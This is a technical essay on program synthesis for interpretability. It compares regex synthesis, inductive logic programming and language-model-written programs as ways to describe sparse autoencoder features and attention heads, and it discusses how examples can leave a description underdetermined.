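Lee and colleagues built a tool called AlphaRegex to help students with textbook exercises. It looks for the cheapest consistent regex. Every character and every operator has a cost, and + costs more than putting two patterns side by side, because a list of alternatives is more likely to overfit the examples. The search works with partial patterns, which have holes (□) where something is still missing:

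1. Start with a list that contains a single hole.
2. Take the cheapest partial pattern off the list. If it has no holes and fits all the examples, return it.
3. Otherwise, fill a hole in every possible way: with a character, with ε or ∅, or with one of the three constructions, which bring new holes. Add the results to the list and go back to step 2.

The list grows quickly. The exercises use only the characters 0 and 1, so there are seven ways to fill a hole. Lee and colleagues calculate that the number of partial patterns at depth *d* of the search can reach 7 to the power 2ᵈ − 1, which is 343 at depth two and 823,543 at depth three. With 26 letters, an apostrophe and a space, there would be 33 ways to fill a hole and, by the same formula, about 43 billion patterns at depth three.

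AlphaRegex avoids most of this work by testing patterns before they are complete. It first fills every hole in a partial pattern with "anything" (`.*`), which gives the broadest pattern it could become. If this misses a positive example, every completion will miss it too. It then fills every hole with "nothing" (∅), which gives the narrowest pattern. If this still matches a negative example, every completion will match it too. AlphaRegex discards any partial pattern that fails either test, without searching its completions. Lee and colleagues prove that these tests never discard a solution.

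Suppose that the positive example is "can't" and the negative examples are "won't" and "can". The tests then treat five partial patterns as follows:

| Partial pattern | Holes filled with anything | Holes filled with nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `w□` | misses "can't" | matches no string | discard |
| `can + □` | matches "can't" | matches "can" | discard |
| `can□*` | matches "can't" | matches "can" | discard |
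| `□n't` | matches "can't" | matches no string | keep |
| `c□t` | matches "can't" | matches no string | keep |

In the first row, a single test rules out every pattern that begins with "w". In the third row, repeating "nothing" zero times leaves the empty string, so the pattern shrinks to `can`. The fourth pattern should stay, because filling the hole with "ca" gives `can't`. But the search will also have to reject, one by one, completions such as `.*n't`, which matches "won't". The "nothing" test can't detect them, because if a required part matches nothing, the whole pattern matches nothing. The test on negative examples therefore works only where a hole is optional or one of several alternatives.

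A further check removes patterns with a useless part. For instance, the `w` in `w + □` matches no positive example, so whatever fills the hole would work just as well alone and be shorter.

If the search can build only from single characters, it returns `can't` itself. The word has five different characters, so any regex that matches it needs at least five characters and four operators, and joining the characters in order gives the smallest such regex. If `.*` is also available and counts as a single character, the smallest consistent regex is `c.*t`, which also matches "cat" and "count". (AlphaRegex has a similar wildcard for "0 or 1".) Adding "cat" as a negative example rules out `c.*t`, and one of the smallest patterns left is `c.*'t`, which also matches "couldn't".

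So the regex that scores as simplest can be a poor description, and small changes to the scoring can turn a very narrow answer into a very broad one. Lee and colleagues defend the preference for simple patterns with Occam's razor, on the assumption that simpler patterns are more general. In the survey *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's warning that simplicity may be desirable for its own sake, but the claim that the simpler of two equally well-fitting rules will make fewer errors on new cases is false if taken literally.

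AlphaRegex found a regex that fits the examples in all 25 exercises in the evaluation, each with 5 to 18 examples, in 6.7 seconds on average. Without the "anything" and "nothing" tests, the average was 284.8 seconds, and the slowest exercise took 4,248 seconds instead of 57. A regex that fits the examples can still be wrong about other strings. One exercise asks for strings with at least two 1s between any two 0s, and AlphaRegex returned `0?(1(10)?)*`, where a question mark makes a part optional. This regex does not match "10", which meets the condition because it has only one 0. The 14 examples for that exercise evidently didn't include a string that exposed the mistake.

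### Splitting the strings, or adding a sentence

Long strings make the search much harder, so one remedy is to split them. In *Neuro-Symbolic Regex Synthesis Framework via Neural Example Splitting*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to divide all the positive strings into corresponding parts. A synthesizer such as AlphaRegex finds a regex for each part, and the program joins the results. If the positive strings are "can't", "won't" and "didn't", a sensible split puts "ca", "wo" and "did" in the first part and "n't" in the second. The regex for the second part is then just "n't", and the synthesizer only has to search for one that fits the very short strings in the first.

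Negative strings can't be treated the same way, because the joined regex might match one of them under a different split. For example, the positive strings "abbaaa", "abaaa" and "aaa" might lead to the regex `ab*aaa?`, which also matches the negative string "aaaa". The program therefore keeps the negative strings whole and tests the complete regex against them when it searches for the last part.

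This method assumes that the parts of a pattern follow one another. ReSyn can also sort the positive strings into groups, find a regex for each group, and join the regexes with +. A trained network selects which kind of split to use, and the program can split the resulting parts again. In the "can't" example, a feature that responds to "can't", "cannot" and "never" would need sorting into groups, since the three words have no useful common structure.

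Kim, Cheon and colleagues tested ReSyn on 1,752 regexes that people had written for practical use. Its regex fitted all the given examples in 68% of cases, but was also right on all the held-out strings in only 42%. GPT-5, prompted with the same examples, achieved 90% and 49%. Some of these failures are harmless, such as a disagreement about the empty string, but it is clearly much easier to find a regex that fits the examples than one that is also right on new strings.

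A search can get better at fitting the examples while getting worse on new strings. In one variation on the experiment, the researchers replaced the network that chooses the splits with a fixed alternation between the two kinds. The share of regexes that fitted their examples rose from 68% to 74%, but the correlation with the correct answers on held-out strings, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.59 to 0.49. The fixed alternation cut the problem into such small pieces that the result came close to a list of the examples.

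The choice of negative strings also affects the evaluation. In one case, the negative strings were positive strings with a few characters changed, and they didn't expose a malformed regex. It scored 0.90 on the same measure, while a regex with the right structure but slightly wrong digit ranges scored 0.82. Testing a feature's description on random non-activating texts has the same weakness.

Without negative examples, the regular expression `.*` fits any set of examples. *Regex+* (Barbone, Pertseva and colleagues) describes synthesis from positive examples as an unsolved challenge because it is hard to avoid generalizing too much or too little. The basic explainer for SAE features has much the same problem because it receives only activating texts.

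A sentence about what the user wants can supply some of the missing information. *Multi-modal Synthesis of Regular Expressions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents Regel, a tool that takes examples and an English sentence. A parser turns the sentence into a sketch, a partial pattern with hints about what belongs in each hole. The search then fills the holes much as AlphaRegex does, but the hints determine what it tries first and make the "anything" and "nothing" tests more precise.

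The sentence doesn't have to be accurate. In Regel's main example, a user asks for numbers with at most 15 digits before the comma and at most three after it, but means a decimal point. The positive examples, such as "12345.1", make this clear. None of them contains a 0, but the word "digits" shows that 0 is allowed. On more than 300 regexes, Regel found the intended one in 80% of cases, compared with 43% for a system that used only the sentence and 26% for one that used only the examples.

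An explainer's description of a feature could replace the user's sentence. "Contractions of can" would suggest a sketch with "can" in one hole and an apostrophe in the next, and the recorded activations would determine the details. But Regel's users know what they want, while an explainer is guessing, so its description could steer the search away from the right pattern.

### Facts, rules and background knowledge

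Regexes are awkward for patterns that depend on the meaning or role of words. A regex for description 5 of the invented example, a pronoun followed by a contracted verb, would have to list every pronoun and every contracted verb. Inductive logic programming (ILP) keeps general knowledge, such as which words are pronouns or contracted verbs, separate from the rule. Cropper and Dumančić define an ILP task by its sets of background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The goal is to find a set of rules that, together with the background knowledge, implies as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible.

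To use ILP on a text, software first turns the text into facts. If each word counts as one token, "I can't go" becomes a text `t1` with tokens `a1`, `a2` and `a3`:

```
in(t1,a1).    in(t1,a2).    in(t1,a3).
next(a1,a2).  next(a2,a3).
i(a1).        cant(a2).     go(a3).
```

The background knowledge adds categories, for example:

```
pronoun(X) :- i(X).     pronoun(X) :- you(X).
verb(X) :- go(X).       verb(X) :- stay(X).
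```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. From the first of these rules and the fact `i(a1)`, the system can derive `pronoun(a1)`. Two of the six descriptions now look like this:

```
activates(T) :- in(T,X), cant(X).
activates(T) :- in(T,X), pronoun(X), next(X,Y), contracted(Y).
```

The first is description 1, the word "can't", and the second is description 5. Background knowledge can also define relations that hold over any distance. For example, two short rules define `before(X,Y)`, which is true if token X comes anywhere before token Y. X comes before Y if Y is the next token after X, or if the next token after X comes before Y. A rule about a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" would need this relation.

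### When one rule is more general than another

An efficient search has to know which rules are broader than others without running them on every text. Most ILP systems use a comparison called subsumption. A rule C subsumes a rule D if some replacement of C's variables turns every part of C into a part of D. With θ for the replacement, the condition is Cθ ⊆ D. Take these two rules:

```
C:  activates(T) :- in(T,X), cant(X).
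D:  activates(T) :- in(T,X), pronoun(X), next(X,Y), in(T,Y), cant(Y).
```

Replacing X with Y in C gives `in(T,Y)` and `cant(Y)`. Both are conditions of D, so C subsumes D and therefore covers every text that D covers.

A rule can cover every text that another rule covers without subsuming it, because subsumption compares only the form of the rules. Given the background knowledge that "I" is a pronoun, a rule requiring a pronoun covers every text that a rule requiring "I" covers, but it doesn't subsume that rule because `pronoun` and `i` are different symbols. ILP systems use subsumption despite this limitation because a program can always decide whether one rule subsumes another, which is impossible in general for implication.

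Subsumption arranges the rules from general to specific, so a system can search in either direction. A top-down system begins with a very general rule and adds conditions until the rule excludes the negative examples. A bottom-up system begins with the positive examples and removes whatever they don't have in common.

### The most specific rule that two examples share

The bottom-up approach goes back to Gordon Plotkin's thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*. Plotkin proved there that any two rules have a least general generalization, the most specific single rule that subsumes both, and that an algorithm can find it. To apply this result to examples, a system writes each text as a rule whose conditions are all the known facts about that text, including those derived from the background knowledge.

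For "I can't go" and "You can't stay", with `t2`, `b1`, `b2` and `b3` as the names in the second text, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Pair every fact about the first text with every fact about the second that uses the same symbol. `pronoun(a1)` pairs with `pronoun(b1)`, and `cant(a2)` with `cant(b2)`. `i(a1)` has no partner, because the second text contains no "I", so it drops out. "You", "go" and "stay" drop out for the same reason.
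2. Within each pair, replace different names by a variable, and always use the same variable for the same two names. `t1` and `t2` become T, `a1` and `b1` become X, `a2` and `b2` become Y, and `a3` and `b3` become Z.
3. Remove conditions that add nothing to the others. The pairing gives 16 conditions, because it also matches the first token of one text with the second token of the other, and so on. Eight remain.

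The result is

```
activates(T) :- in(T,X), in(T,Y), in(T,Z), next(X,Y), next(Y,Z),
                pronoun(X), cant(Y), verb(Z).
```

This rule matches text that contains a pronoun, then "can't", then a verb. "We can't see" fits, but "Anna's dog can't bark" does not, because "dog" is not a pronoun. Generalizing the rule to cover this sentence removes `pronoun(X)` and leaves "can't" between any word and a verb. Covering "Can't complain" removes the need for a word before "can't", and covering "No, I can't" removes the verb. The rule then requires "can't" and any two neighboring words, which in practice is the same as description 1.

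The least general generalization keeps every feature the examples happen to share until a new example lacks it. It therefore tends to be too narrow, whereas `c.*t`, the simplest regex with a wildcard, was too broad. Any single rule that subsumes all the positive examples must also subsume their least general generalization. If that generalization covers a negative example, no single rule written with these symbols can fit, and the system needs either several rules or a richer vocabulary.

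Cropper and Dumančić report that bottom-up systems are usually very fast but tend to produce unnecessarily long rules. The examples given to explainers would make the rules even longer. Two texts of 32 tokens have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of `in` facts and 31 × 31 = 961 pairs of `next` facts, before counting any facts about words. The texts will also share many incidental properties, such as containing a comma or the word "the".

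### Learning from rules that fail

In *Learning programs by learning from failures*, Cropper and Morel (2020) describe a system that makes use of every wrong guess. They named it Popper after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The system proposes a rule or a set of rules, tests it on the examples, and turns any failure into constraints on later proposals:

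- If the proposal covers a negative example, it is too general, and everything more general than it must be wrong as well.
- If the proposal misses a positive example, it is too specific, and everything more specific than it must be wrong as well.

The system tries short proposals before long ones. Suppose that the positive examples are "I can't go", "You can't stay" and "Anna's dog can't bark", and the negative examples are "I won't go" and "She bought bread". A possible course of the search is:

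| Proposed condition | Test result | What the system rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains a token | covers both negatives | any rule set that includes this rule |
| It contains a pronoun | misses Anna's dog, covers both negatives | the same rule with conditions added, and any rule set that includes it |
| It contains a contracted verb | covers "I won't go" | any rule set that includes this rule |
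| It contains "can't" | no mistakes | nothing, because the search is over |

The second failure lets the system rule out description 5 without testing it, because a pronoun followed by a contracted verb is a special case of a pronoun. The third failure does not rule out special cases, so the system could still propose a contracted verb at the end of a sentence. A rule set covers a text if any of its rules does, so adding a rule can only make the set more general.

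In Cropper and Morel's example of finding the last element of a list, eight candidate programs require only three tests. They prove that these constraints never remove a correct solution, because a rule that subsumes another also implies it. A further constraint drops every rule set containing a rule that covers no positive example, such as "the text contains won't", or a more specific version of that rule, because the smallest correct rule set doesn't need it. This constraint doesn't apply to rules that depend on each other. If a solution exists within the user's length limits, Popper finds the shortest one.

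*Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (2021) extends the system to look for the part of a failed rule that caused the failure. For instance, "a pronoun, then can't, then a verb" misses "Anna's dog can't bark", and the pronoun condition alone explains the failure. Tracing the failure to that condition lets the system discard every rule that requires a pronoun, rather than only more specific versions of the failed rule. The additional constraints greatly reduced learning times.

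### What real features would require

The examples above work because somebody has already supplied the right symbols. Cropper and Dumančić call the choice of background knowledge crucial, and it can go wrong in both directions. Without a symbol for "pronoun", no rule can express description 5 briefly. With too many irrelevant symbols, the search space becomes too large. Cropper and Morel give a formula for its size. If there are *p* symbols for conditions, each with at most *a* arguments, and a rule may use *v* variables, there are at most *p*·*v*ᵃ possible conditions. The number of single rules with up to *m* conditions is then at most

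vᵃ · [C(pvᵃ, 1) + C(pvᵃ, 2) + … + C(pvᵃ, m)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 20 symbols, two arguments, three variables and four conditions, the limit is about 390 million rules. With 200 symbols, it is about 10,000 times as large. Popper doesn't list the rules in advance, and Cropper and Morel ran it on spaces of about a million and about 10¹⁶ rules, so these numbers are not hopeless. But 200 symbols are few for a model whose features range from "'t" after "can" to the names of musicians.

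Some ILP systems can invent symbols. In the survey's standard example, a system given only the relations "mother" and "father" defines a new symbol equivalent to "parent" and uses it to write a shorter rule for grandparents. A system could also define a symbol from a list of color words, but it would cover only the colors in the examples. A language model could label tokens as colors or musicians instead, but its mistakes would enter the background knowledge, which most ILP systems assume to be perfect.

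Mistakes in the examples also cause problems. A feature's value varies continuously, so a text can fall just above or below the threshold for reasons that have little to do with the main pattern. Suppose "She bought bread" ends up among the activating texts by accident. Generalizing the rule from the first three "can't" sentences to include it removes `cant(Y)`, and the new rule covers almost any sentence with a verb. AlphaRegex also returns only patterns that fit every example. In Popper, one mislabelled text could rule out the correct description along with all its special cases.

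Many ILP systems tolerate noise by accepting a rule that gets a few examples wrong if it does well on the rest. The version of Popper that Cropper and Morel describe can't handle noise, but Cropper and Dumančić list the system as tolerant of it, probably because of later work. Another system, ∂ILP, lets a fact be true to a degree between 0 and 1, which might suit vague categories such as "musician", although it works only with a finite list of facts. Raising the activation threshold would also help, since a feature's strongest activations tend to be the cleanest, but the description would then apply only to strong activations.

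Speed is a greater obstacle for regexes than for logic rules. At 6.7 seconds per feature, searching for regexes for a dictionary of 131,000 features would take about ten days on one machine, and the 6.7-second figure comes from short strings of 0s and 1s. Lee and colleagues also found that more examples usually slow the search, even though they provide better evidence. Kim, Han and colleagues adapted AlphaRegex to practical patterns by replacing whole substrings, such as "function", with single symbols, and the same shortcut would work for words in activating texts. With both regexes and logic rules, once software has recorded a feature's activations, testing a candidate on those texts doesn't require running the language model again.

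A search of papers from 2024 onward found none that applied inductive logic programming or regex synthesis to a language model's features. Mu and Andreas's beam search over concept formulas is closely related, but its formulas combine fixed labels and have no variables for individual tokens.

People have written logical tests for features by hand. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this for induction, the behavior of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, the researchers selected 586 features that depend strongly on an attention head known for induction, then checked whether each one behaved consistently with induction in more than 60% of trials. Of these, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that barely depend on that head. The test separates the two groups well, but the researchers already knew which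 rule to look for.

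## Language models as writers of programs

AlphaRegex and Popper try candidate programs from short to long, most of which a person would never think of. A language model can instead read the examples and use what it learned in training to write a few likely programs. Software then runs these programs, scores them against the examples as exactly as in the earlier systems, and keeps the best.

Before language models could write explanatory programs, some researchers searched for them by making random changes. In *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016) proposed explaining a single classifier decision with a short program. Their prototype randomly varied the case, recorded the classifier's answers, and searched for a program that gave the same answers. The search randomly added, removed or replaced pieces of a program, and allowed only programs with fewer than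 eight pieces. The results were readable rules about columns such as age and education, without loops or variables.

*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) compared Popper with a version in which a language model generates the rules and a logic interpreter still tests them. In each round, the model proposed three candidates. If none was right, it received the failed rule and some of the examples that the rule got wrong. Popper and all three language models tested solved all 30 tasks. The language models needed 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average, compared with 6.8 for Popper, but took 334 to 1,632 seconds per task, compared with 82 for Popper.

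Meaningful names helped the models but were not necessary. When Benterki and colleagues replaced names such as `parent` with meaningless labels, the models still solved every task but needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many rounds. However, the tasks come from Popper's public test suite, so the models may have seen similar solutions in training.

The change also removes Popper's guarantee, so a rule may exist even if the language model finds none. The exact test can also miss errors that the examples don't expose. In one task without negative examples, GPT 5.4 Pro "simplified" a correct set of rules into a wrong one that passed the test.

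### Programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs for the attention heads of real language models. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It computes weights that set how much each token takes from each of the others. These weights form a table with a row for each receiving token and a column for each supplying token, and every row adds up to 1.

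The head computes its weights from the model's internal states, while the program has to predict them from the text alone. The method has six steps:

1. Run the model on short, simple stories from a dataset called TinyStories and record each head's weights.
2. Keep the top 2.5% of the weights and list them as pairs of tokens. For one GPT-2 head, the list shows that "He", "me" and "everywhere" each attend almost entirely to themselves.
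3. Give the list to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and ask for a Python function that turns any sentence into a table of weights.
4. Run the function and compare its tables with the real ones. Code that doesn't run scores zero.
5. Show the language model the cases on which the program did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
6. Keep whichever version scores higher on stories held out for this purpose.

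The score is a version of intersection over union (IoU) for weights. If A is the real table and Â is the program's, then

IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ).

In an invented example, the head at the last token of "I can't go" puts 0.7 of its weight on "I", 0.2 on "can" and 0.1 on "'t", while the program puts all of its weight on "I". Adding up the smaller of the two weights on each token gives 0.7, and adding up the larger gives 1.3, so the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Since every row adds up to 1, a program that places a share s of the weight correctly has an IoU of s/(2 − s).

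Hayes and colleagues obtained 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150, or about nine cents per head. At that rate, programs for a million features would cost about $90,000, compared with the $200 that Paulo and colleagues paid for English descriptions from a cheaper model.

They then scored the programs in two ways, using either the program written for a given head or the program from the whole library that fits that head best.

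| Model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Head's own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | not measured | not measured |

The main text and the appendix give different figures for the mean IoU of the best programs. If the higher figures are right, the programs place roughly 82% to 88% of the weight correctly. The programs fit the fourth model, BERT, much worse, perhaps because its heads can also attend to later tokens.

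These scores are high partly because many heads are simple. A substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads send most of their attention weight to the first token, and a very short program can do the same. The best programs easily beat three baselines: a random token in each row, one random column, and uniform weights. A baseline that always picks the first token would have been harder to beat, but the comparison doesn't include one.

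### Why another head's program usually fits better

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. These percentages make the programs look worse than they are, because each head's own program is compared with all the others and a near tie counts as a loss. Still, the head's own program was best for six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama, and chance alone would produce one on average if a library held one program per head and the programs were assigned at random.

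The difference in fit is stronger evidence. In TinyLlama, the program written from a head's own examples places about 44% of the weight correctly, while the best program in the library places about 80% correctly. Picking the highest of several hundred scores inflates the second figure a little, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

The language model was good at writing plausible programs but poor at identifying which one a given head follows, so that choice depended mostly on the score. It was probably poor at this because the prompt shows only the strongest weights on a few sentences, and the language model treats coincidences in them as rules. Hayes and colleagues report that programs sometimes contain structure that isn't in the head, such as a diagonal pattern in the program for one BERT head.

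The standard pipeline for SAE features keeps the description that the explainer wrote from each feature's own examples, even if a description written for another feature would fit better. Trying every description on every feature might improve the results. The gain could be smaller than for attention heads, since training is supposed to make the features in a dictionary different from one another, while many heads do nearly the same thing.

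### Replacing heads with programs

A program produces the same kind of table as a head, so it can replace the head in the model. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads one after another, starting with those whose programs had the highest IoU, and measured the change in perplexity on TinyStories. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the average increase was as low as 16%. When they used programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5% to 10% of the heads.

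The wrong programs are a weak comparison because misleading information can harm a model more than no information. Deleting the head, which sets its contribution to zero, is a better one. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did equally well until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that the first heads in this order are mostly attention sinks, which put nearly all their attention weight on one token and contribute almost nothing. This weakens another piece of their evidence, that replacing a head does less damage when its program has a high IoU. If a head contributes little, it may be easy to approximate with a program, and replacing it may do little damage however good the program is.

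They also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, physical situations and everyday reasoning. Accuracy didn't fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30% to 40% of the heads, so they conclude that the programs "almost completely capture" what those heads do. The comparison with deletion doesn't support this for two of the three models. Deleting the same heads preserved accuracy about as well as replacing them until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Each set also had only 200 questions, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are therefore the best evidence that the programs reproduce some of what the heads do.

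### What running code adds to a description

The main advantage of code is that it has a fixed extension, unlike an English description or the fields of a semantic regex. In the notation of the invented example, description 1 could be this function, which returns 1 for each token that should activate the feature and 0 for the rest:

```python
def feature(tokens):
    return [int(i > 0 and tokens[i-1] == "can" and t == "'t")
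            for i, t in enumerate(tokens)]
```

The program's mistakes are just as definite. It misses "Can't complain" because "Can" and "can" are different strings, whereas a person who reads the description "the word can't" would include it.

Code also takes little compute to run, which makes it practical to select programs from a large library. Trying all of TinyLlama's programs on all of its heads takes about 496,000 pairings. With English descriptions, a language model would have to reread the test texts for each one.

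The third advantage is substitution. The same test would work for SAE features if the program returned a strength for each token instead of a 0 or 1. Software could replace the feature's values with these strengths before the decoder rebuilds the internal state, then measure how much the model's predictions change.

None of this guarantees that a program is correct on untested texts. The attention programs will run on a contract or a page of source code, but their scores and the perplexity tests are both based on TinyStories. The multiple-choice questions use other kinds of text, but they can't reveal small errors.

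The programs also replace only part of an attention head: they predict which tokens it attends to, while the original model still computes what information it passes on. Some of the rule may be hidden in the libraries the programs can use, such as spaCy, which labels grammar with its own trained model.

### Reading a program off the network's states

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, took an earlier route from networks to Python. Their method, MIPS, derives a program from a network's internal states instead of having a language model guess one. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state at each step:

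1. Train the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, and simplify its weights.
2. Group the internal states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. The network is now a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each input.
3. Search for short formulas that reproduce the table, and write them as Python.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The resulting program adds numbers the way children learn to at school.

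MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to infer each program from examples, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS failed when the states were too noisy to form clean clusters or when the network stored information as continuous quantities. The second problem would be serious for SAE features, whose values are continuous. Michaud and colleagues left transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work.

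### Fitting the examples and finding the rule

An attention head may not follow any short rule, so a poor program for it doesn't prove that the language model is bad at induction. Other tests use examples generated from a rule that the researchers know. Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, built several small worlds for each task. Each world contains a few objects with two possible properties and two possible relations, and some of the objects carry a label. The task is to find one logical formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. One such formula is

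∀y (R(x,y) → ∃z S(y,z)),

which means that everything x is related to by R is itself related to something by S. A common mistake was to turn a condition on all related objects into a condition on just one of them.

In a follow-up study from August 2026, Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, gave newer models up to six attempts at 64 of the harder tasks. One method repeated the same prompt. The other kept the best formula so far, repaired it with small edits, and showed the model the remaining errors. For comparison, two programs without a language model searched through formulas for up to 30 minutes per task. The best language model was GPT-5.6 Sol. Converted from percentages, the results are:

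| Method | Fits every label | Also right in every new world |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated prompt | 50 of 64 | 19 of 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with repair | 57 of 64 | 21 of 64 |
| Search through general formulas | 10 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
| Search through templates made for these tasks | 18 of 64 | 16 of 64 |

With repair, GPT-5.6 Sol fitted 89.1% of the tasks, but its rule held in every new world for only 32.8%. Repair added seven formulas that fit, but only two more that held in every new world. GPT-5 showed a similar gap on the practical regexes in the ReSyn tests. The search with templates found far fewer formulas, but nearly all of them were right. Its templates excluded most of the wrong ones, but nobody has such templates for the features of a language model.

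The wrong formulas were often long lists of special cases, much like a regex that joins all the positive strings. Every formula no longer than the one Batzoglou had used to generate the labels was right in every new world, compared with at most 1.7% of formulas more than 25 symbols longer. But shortening a formula helped only if it got down to about the true length, which is unknown for a real feature.

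Language models can often recover exact patterns from strings, although nested repetition makes this harder. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) gave models randomly chosen, labeled strings and asked for a regex equivalent to the hidden one. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort succeeded in 90.5% of cases when the hidden regex had one level of repetition, 71.4% when it had two, and 75.0% when it had three. The open model GPT-oss-120B succeeded in 52.4%, 14.3% and 19.0% of cases, respectively. Given few examples, models tended to write long, overly specific patterns unless the prompt asked for simple ones.

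Language models also start with guesses that are too narrow when the rule is a category of meaning, which is closer to what many features respond to. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, by Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), a model sees three words, such as the names of three vertebrates, and has to work out that the hidden category is "animal". It can propose more words and learn whether they fit. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75% of games. The models' guesses were usually narrower than the true category, and models that mostly tried words that fit their current guess did worse.

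Applying a rule is generally easier for a language model than finding it. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules. Most models did better when given the rule alone than when given 512 examples without it. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 83.7% with the rule and 87.7% with the examples. In the standard pipeline, the explainer finds a rule and the scorer applies it, so a weaker model may be good enough for scoring but not for writing descriptions.

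When several programs fit all the examples, the score can't distinguish them, and the weight the language model gives each program isn't a reliable guide to which is right. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, sampled many Python programs from each of six small open models and grouped those that gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. If the weights were reliable, a group with 80% of the weight would be right about 80% of the time. For every model, the group with the most weight was right far less often than its share implied.

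## When the examples do not settle the description

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell analyzed the version space, the set of all descriptions in a language *L* that get every example right, in a 1982 paper. With *P* and *N* again standing for the activating and non-activating examples, and E(d) for the extension of *d*, it is

V = {d in L : E(d) contains every text in P and no text in N}.

A new example can remove descriptions from V but never add any. A richer description language can add descriptions but never remove any.

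All six descriptions of the invented "can't" feature belong to V, because each covers the three activating texts and neither of the other two.

Mitchell showed that a program can represent the whole version space by storing only its narrowest and broadest members, because any description between two consistent ones is also consistent. Among the six, the narrowest are descriptions 1 (the word "can't") and 5 (a pronoun, then a contracted verb). The broadest are descriptions 3 (negated auxiliaries), 4 (apostrophes) and 6 (words beginning with "can"). Description 2 (contractions in "n't") lies between 1 and 3. All six cover "They can't swim", so if one of them is right, the feature activates on that text. Whether it activates on "I won't go" is unsettled, because four of them cover that text and two don't.

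### Different words or different extensions

Having several descriptions is harmless if they cover exactly the same texts. For example, "the word can't" and "the contracted form of cannot" give the same predictions.

A feature is underdetermined if V contains descriptions with different extensions. How much this matters depends on the source of the texts. The disagreement between two descriptions on a source Q is the probability that a random text from Q belongs to exactly one of their extensions. The descriptions "the word can't" and "any contraction in n't" have a disagreement above zero on almost any collection of English, since "don't" and "won't" are common.

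The descriptions "the word can't" and "the word can't, unless it appears 500 times in a row" match different sets of texts, but they probably agree on every text in an ordinary corpus. Someone who uses the description to sort web pages loses nothing by picking the wrong one. The difference could matter if the texts came from an attacker looking for strange inputs that a monitoring system would miss.

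What counts as ordinary text also depends on the corpus. Printed books usually have curly apostrophes, while many web pages have straight ones. If the people who prepared a corpus converted all apostrophes to straight ones, no example from it can show whether a feature also responds to "can’t" with a curly apostrophe.

### How the choice of examples leaves descriptions open

Many explainers are given only the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on "can't" and 4 on every other contraction in "n't". In a large corpus, the 20 strongest texts will all contain "can't", and descriptions 1 and 2 will both fit them. If any value above zero counts as active, only description 2 is right, but the first text that shows this is far down the ranking.

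Random non-activating texts mostly rule out only very broad descriptions, for the same reason that random test texts seldom expose the mistake in "2000 and 2001". Suppose a feature responds only to "can't", and that among the texts that don't activate it, 20% contain an apostrophe and 1% contain another contraction in "n't" (both percentages are invented). A random sample of 20 will almost certainly eliminate description 4, but description 2 will survive about four times out of five. The closer a wrong description is to the truth, the rarer the texts that expose it. Delphi's contrastive explainer avoids some of this problem.

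A third cause, which remains even if the explainer sees every text in the corpus, is that two descriptions can cover exactly the same texts in it. For example, if every "can't" in the corpus follows a pronoun, only text from outside the corpus can distinguish "the word can't" from "a pronoun followed by can't".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a related problem that the philosopher found in a 1928 book by Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted to recover properties such as colors from a bare record of which experiences resemble one another. His rule groups experiences that all resemble each other and treats each group as a property. In one of the encyclopedia's arrangements of six colored bars, green appears only on bars that also have some black. The rule finds the black group and the red group but no green one, because every green bar also resembles the bars that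 have black without green. Goodman called this the "constant companionship difficulty". Unlike Carnap's rule, an explainer can read the texts and distinguish a pronoun from "can't", but it still cannot tell which of the two the feature needs.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

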